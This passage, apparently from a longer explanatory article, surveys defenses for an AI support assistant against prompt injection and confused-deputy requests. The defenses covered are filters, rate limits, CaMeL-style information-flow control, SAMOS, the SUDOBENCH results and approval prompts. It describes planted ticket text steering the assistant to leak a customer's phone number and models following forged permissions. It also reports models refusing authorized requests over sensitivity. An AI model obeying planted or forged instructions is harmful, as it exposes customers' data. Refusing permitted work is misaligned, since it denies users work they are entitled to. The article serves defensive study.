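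A policy could instead catch the ticket as the assistant reads it. Databricks has a built-in policy that sends a tool's result to a second model, which checks it for injected instructions. In its own experiment with a few hundred malicious prompts, Databricks found that similar, customized filters cut the success rate of attacks by more than 90 percent. But the prompts came from a fixed public collection, and attackers who revise their text succeed much more often than tests on such collections suggest. The second model can also give different results for the same ticket, and each check adds a delay and the cost of another model call.

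### Rate limits

An administrator can also cap the number of calls to an MCP Service, either for all users combined or for each user or group. Databricks refuses calls over the cap with HTTP error 429.

At 60 calls a minute and one record per call, copying 10,000 customer records would take

10,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 167 minutes,

or nearly three hours, which gives an administrator time to notice and revoke the grant. The outsider needs only one call, so a cap doesn't protect customer 4417. Ben could also stay under it for as long as he liked. A lower cap slows a thief further, but it also interrupts the assistant on a busy morning, and with a shared cap one heavy user can use up everybody's calls.

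### Following the data

Ana's question differs from the outsider's in where the request came from and where the answer goes. Information-flow control tracks both. It labels data, carries the labels along as programs copy and combine the data, and blocks any flow that the labels don't permit.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), brought this to AI agents. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it divides the work between two models. If Ana asks for a summary of the morning's tickets, it goes roughly as follows:

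1. A privileged model reads Ana's request but none of the tickets. It writes a plan as a short program: fetch the tickets, summarize them, show Ana the summary.
2. An interpreter, a program that carries out the plan line by line, fetches the tickets.
3. A quarantined model reads the tickets and returns a summary. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the summary with labels for its sources and for who may read it.
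5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels on the values and allows or refuses the call.

The outsider's text reaches only the quarantined model. It can distort the summary, but it can't add a customer lookup to a plan that the privileged model has already written.

Separating the models is not enough if the plan includes a lookup. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to answer each ticket with the delivery date of the customer's order. The outsider's text could make the quarantined model return 4417 as the customer number, and the interpreter would fetch that record as planned. The labels are meant for this case. If the record's label allows only Ana and customer 4417 to read it, the policy blocks any reply to the outsider that includes its contents. This check protects against an attacker who influences a value without choosing the tool. It resembles the tracking methods that Rajani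 and colleagues compared with capabilities.

CaMeL doesn't by itself stop Ben, because his request is trusted and the privileged model writes its plan from it. The company would need a policy that includes his permissions, or a database that checks them.

CaMeL checks its policies one call at a time, while the plan is running. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, examines the whole plan first. It turns the program into a diagram of every order in which the steps could happen and uses a model checker, a tool that searches all of them, to test rules such as

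**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

**AG** means "at every point on every path", and "tainted" means the value depends on untrusted data. The rule therefore forbids any payment whose recipient or amount an outsider could have influenced. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns an example of the violation, and the privileged model can try to repair the plan before any tool runs. CaMeLoT assumes a loop might run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

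### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks such as banking while attackers plant text in its tool results. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks and performed tasks about as well as an unprotected agent. Later tests also found that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but their results for task performance differed.

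In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed fewer than a third of the tasks when there was no attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) compares CaMeL with a system called Randori. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares its own policy, which tracks where data came from, with the policy of FIDES, another information-flow system.

| Test | Strict information-flow control | Alternative |
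|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL: 29 of 97 tasks (30%) | SecureClaw: 59 of 97 (61%) |
| *The LLMbda Calculus* | CaMeL with policies on: 18 of 48 (37.5%) | Randori: roughly double |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | FIDES policy: 33.2% | Provenance policy: 62.5% |

The tests used different models and tasks, so the figures are comparable only within a row. Each test was run by people presenting a rival system, and the first adapted CaMeL's code to fit the benchmark, which may have lowered its score. Still, in all three tests, strict control completed about a third of the tasks and the alternative completed about twice as many. *The LLMbda Calculus* attributes CaMeL's losses to rules so strict that many tasks become impossible. A company might accept that limitation for an agent that moves money, but probably not for a support assistant.

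CaMeL also requires developers to build the agent around its interpreter. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes a simpler system, SAMOS, which puts a gateway between an unmodified agent and its MCP servers. SAMOS labels tools instead of individual values. Each tool gets a high or low rating for the confidentiality of what it reads, and another for where it writes. The gateway also keeps a rating for the session and updates it after every call.

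Ntousakis tried SAMOS on the GitHub attack. When the agent read the public issues, the gateway gave the session a low rating. The planted text then led the agent to try to open a private repository, which has a high rating, and the gateway blocked the call. One difficulty is that the same GitHub tool reads both public and private files, so either the tool must report which kind it has opened or its developer must split it into two tools.

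Under the same rule, the gateway would refuse every customer record lookup after the support assistant had read a ticket, because tickets come from the public and customer records are confidential. This would stop the outsider's attack, but it would also block Ana's request for the delivery date of an order mentioned in a ticket. Ntousakis recognizes that two levels may be too few for complex work and that people have to label each tool by hand. He tested only one attack and did not measure how many legitimate tasks SAMOS blocks.

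### Whether models can judge for themselves

A simpler approach would be to tell the model who is asking and what they may do, and let it refuse unauthorised requests. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. It first examines four open-source programs, OpenClaw and three related ones, that connect agents to chat channels and tools. None of them gives the model a reliable user identity or a list of the user's permissions.

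The benchmark consists of 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. The two scenarios in a pair contain the same request, document and target. Only a fact about authority changes, so the agent should carry out the request in one scenario and refuse it in the other. A model passes a pair only if it gets both right, so a model that always obeys or always refuses scores zero. Siu and colleagues recorded which tool calls each model made but did not execute them.

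The pairs come in three kinds, with 45 of each. In each confused deputy pair, a verified user makes a request that their permissions cover in one half of the pair but not in the other, as with Ana and Ben. The table shows the share of pairs that a model passed, averaged over ten models, first without any information about authority and then with the most relevant piece.

| Kind of pair | What changes | Information added | Passed without it | Passed with it |
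|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | The user's permissions | List of permissions | 4.9% | 51.8% |
| Instruction in a document | Whether the author is a verified colleague | Label with the author | 6.2% | 49.6% |
| Verified colleague's instruction | The permissions for the session | List of permissions | 6.2% | 50.2% |

The two halves of each pair look identical to a model that lacks the information, so the few passes are due to chance. Models that had the information still failed about half the pairs. The list of permissions raised GLM 5.1's score on the confused deputy pairs by 67 percentage points but Grok 4.20's by only 2.

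When Siu and colleagues supplied both the list and the label, models refused 86 percent of unauthorized requests, up from 40 percent, but they got no better at carrying out authorized ones, completing only about 63 percent. In about a fifth of the failed authorized requests that the researchers examined, the model refused because the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, without mentioning anyone's permissions. Some other failures occurred because the test environment couldn't supply a file or the model ran out of turns.

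Models can also follow forged permissions. When the researchers wrote a false label or permission into a document, models followed it in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 followed 9 of 15 false permissions. They tested only simple forgeries.

Siu and colleagues also calculated that a perfect check, one that blocked every unauthorized call, would raise the share of pairs passed from 49 to 63 percent. The share would not rise further because no check can make a model carry out a request it has wrongly refused. For confused deputy pairs, a program can do this check without the model by looking up permissions in a list. For instructions in documents, the check would have to identify which text caused the call, which CaMeL tries to track.

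The tests took place in April and May 2026, and newer models may do better. Telling the assistant about Ana's and Ben's permissions is still worthwhile because it takes only a few lines of text. But if a company relied on this alone, whether Ben gets the phone number would depend on how each model responded to each request.

### Asking a person

The remaining option is to ask Ana to approve the call. A Databricks policy can hold a call for approval when an agent tries to write something on a user's behalf. SC Media recommends splitting important changes into two tools, one to draft the change and another to carry it out after checking that the draft is recent and, if necessary, that a person agrees. If the assistant had to show Ana its reply to the outsider, she could notice a phone number she had never asked for. Approval by Ben would be useless because he wants the record.

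An approval prompt helps only if it shows what will happen. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, which often ask for approval of a command that starts several other programs. In one demonstration, the command was `npm run build`, which runs a script from the project. One version of the script wrote a file, and another also contacted a web address. Both versions ran under the same command, so anyone who saw only the command could not tell which one would run.

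The researchers compared 111 records of an agent's requested actions with the effects that followed. They sorted the effects into six kinds, such as writing a file or using the network. In 40 cases, the record left out at least one kind of effect that occurred. Knowing what such commands generally do would have reduced this to 17 cases, and reading the project's files beforehand would have reduced it to 13. For the 11 runs on real public projects, the corresponding counts were 10, 2 and 0.

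These figures measure incomplete records, not successful attacks. Only eight of the 40 cases had evidence that someone had approved the command, and none met the researchers' full standard for linking an approval to the effects that followed. The six kinds are also too broad for the support assistant, because a prompt could correctly list network use but omit that the message contains customer 4417's phone number.

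Zhang and colleagues then had a program read the project's files in advance and add the predicted effects to the record. In 17 new workflows, the number of missing effects fell from 10 to 3. However, the accompanying policy required another approval in 17 of 18 cases, and in nine of those the workflow did nothing beyond what the command alone had disclosed. A stricter rule would have required another approval in only seven cases, but it would have missed two of the seven cases in which the command alone did not disclose everything the workflow did.

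People tire of frequent approval prompts, and some Claude Desktop users switch to "Always Allow" as a result. Databricks can reuse an approval for a later matching call, even if the two calls have different request tags. These tags are labels that a caller attaches, for example to name a project. The approval prompt doesn't show them, so Databricks advises against using approvals to enforce rules about tags.

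For the support assistant, the company could ask Ana to approve only replies that contain something from a customer record, and show her the full text, the recipient and the customer whose record the assistant opened. She would still have to read each of these replies, and if most tickets need one, she would be checking nearly all of the assistant's work. The outsider could succeed if she missed a single malicious reply.
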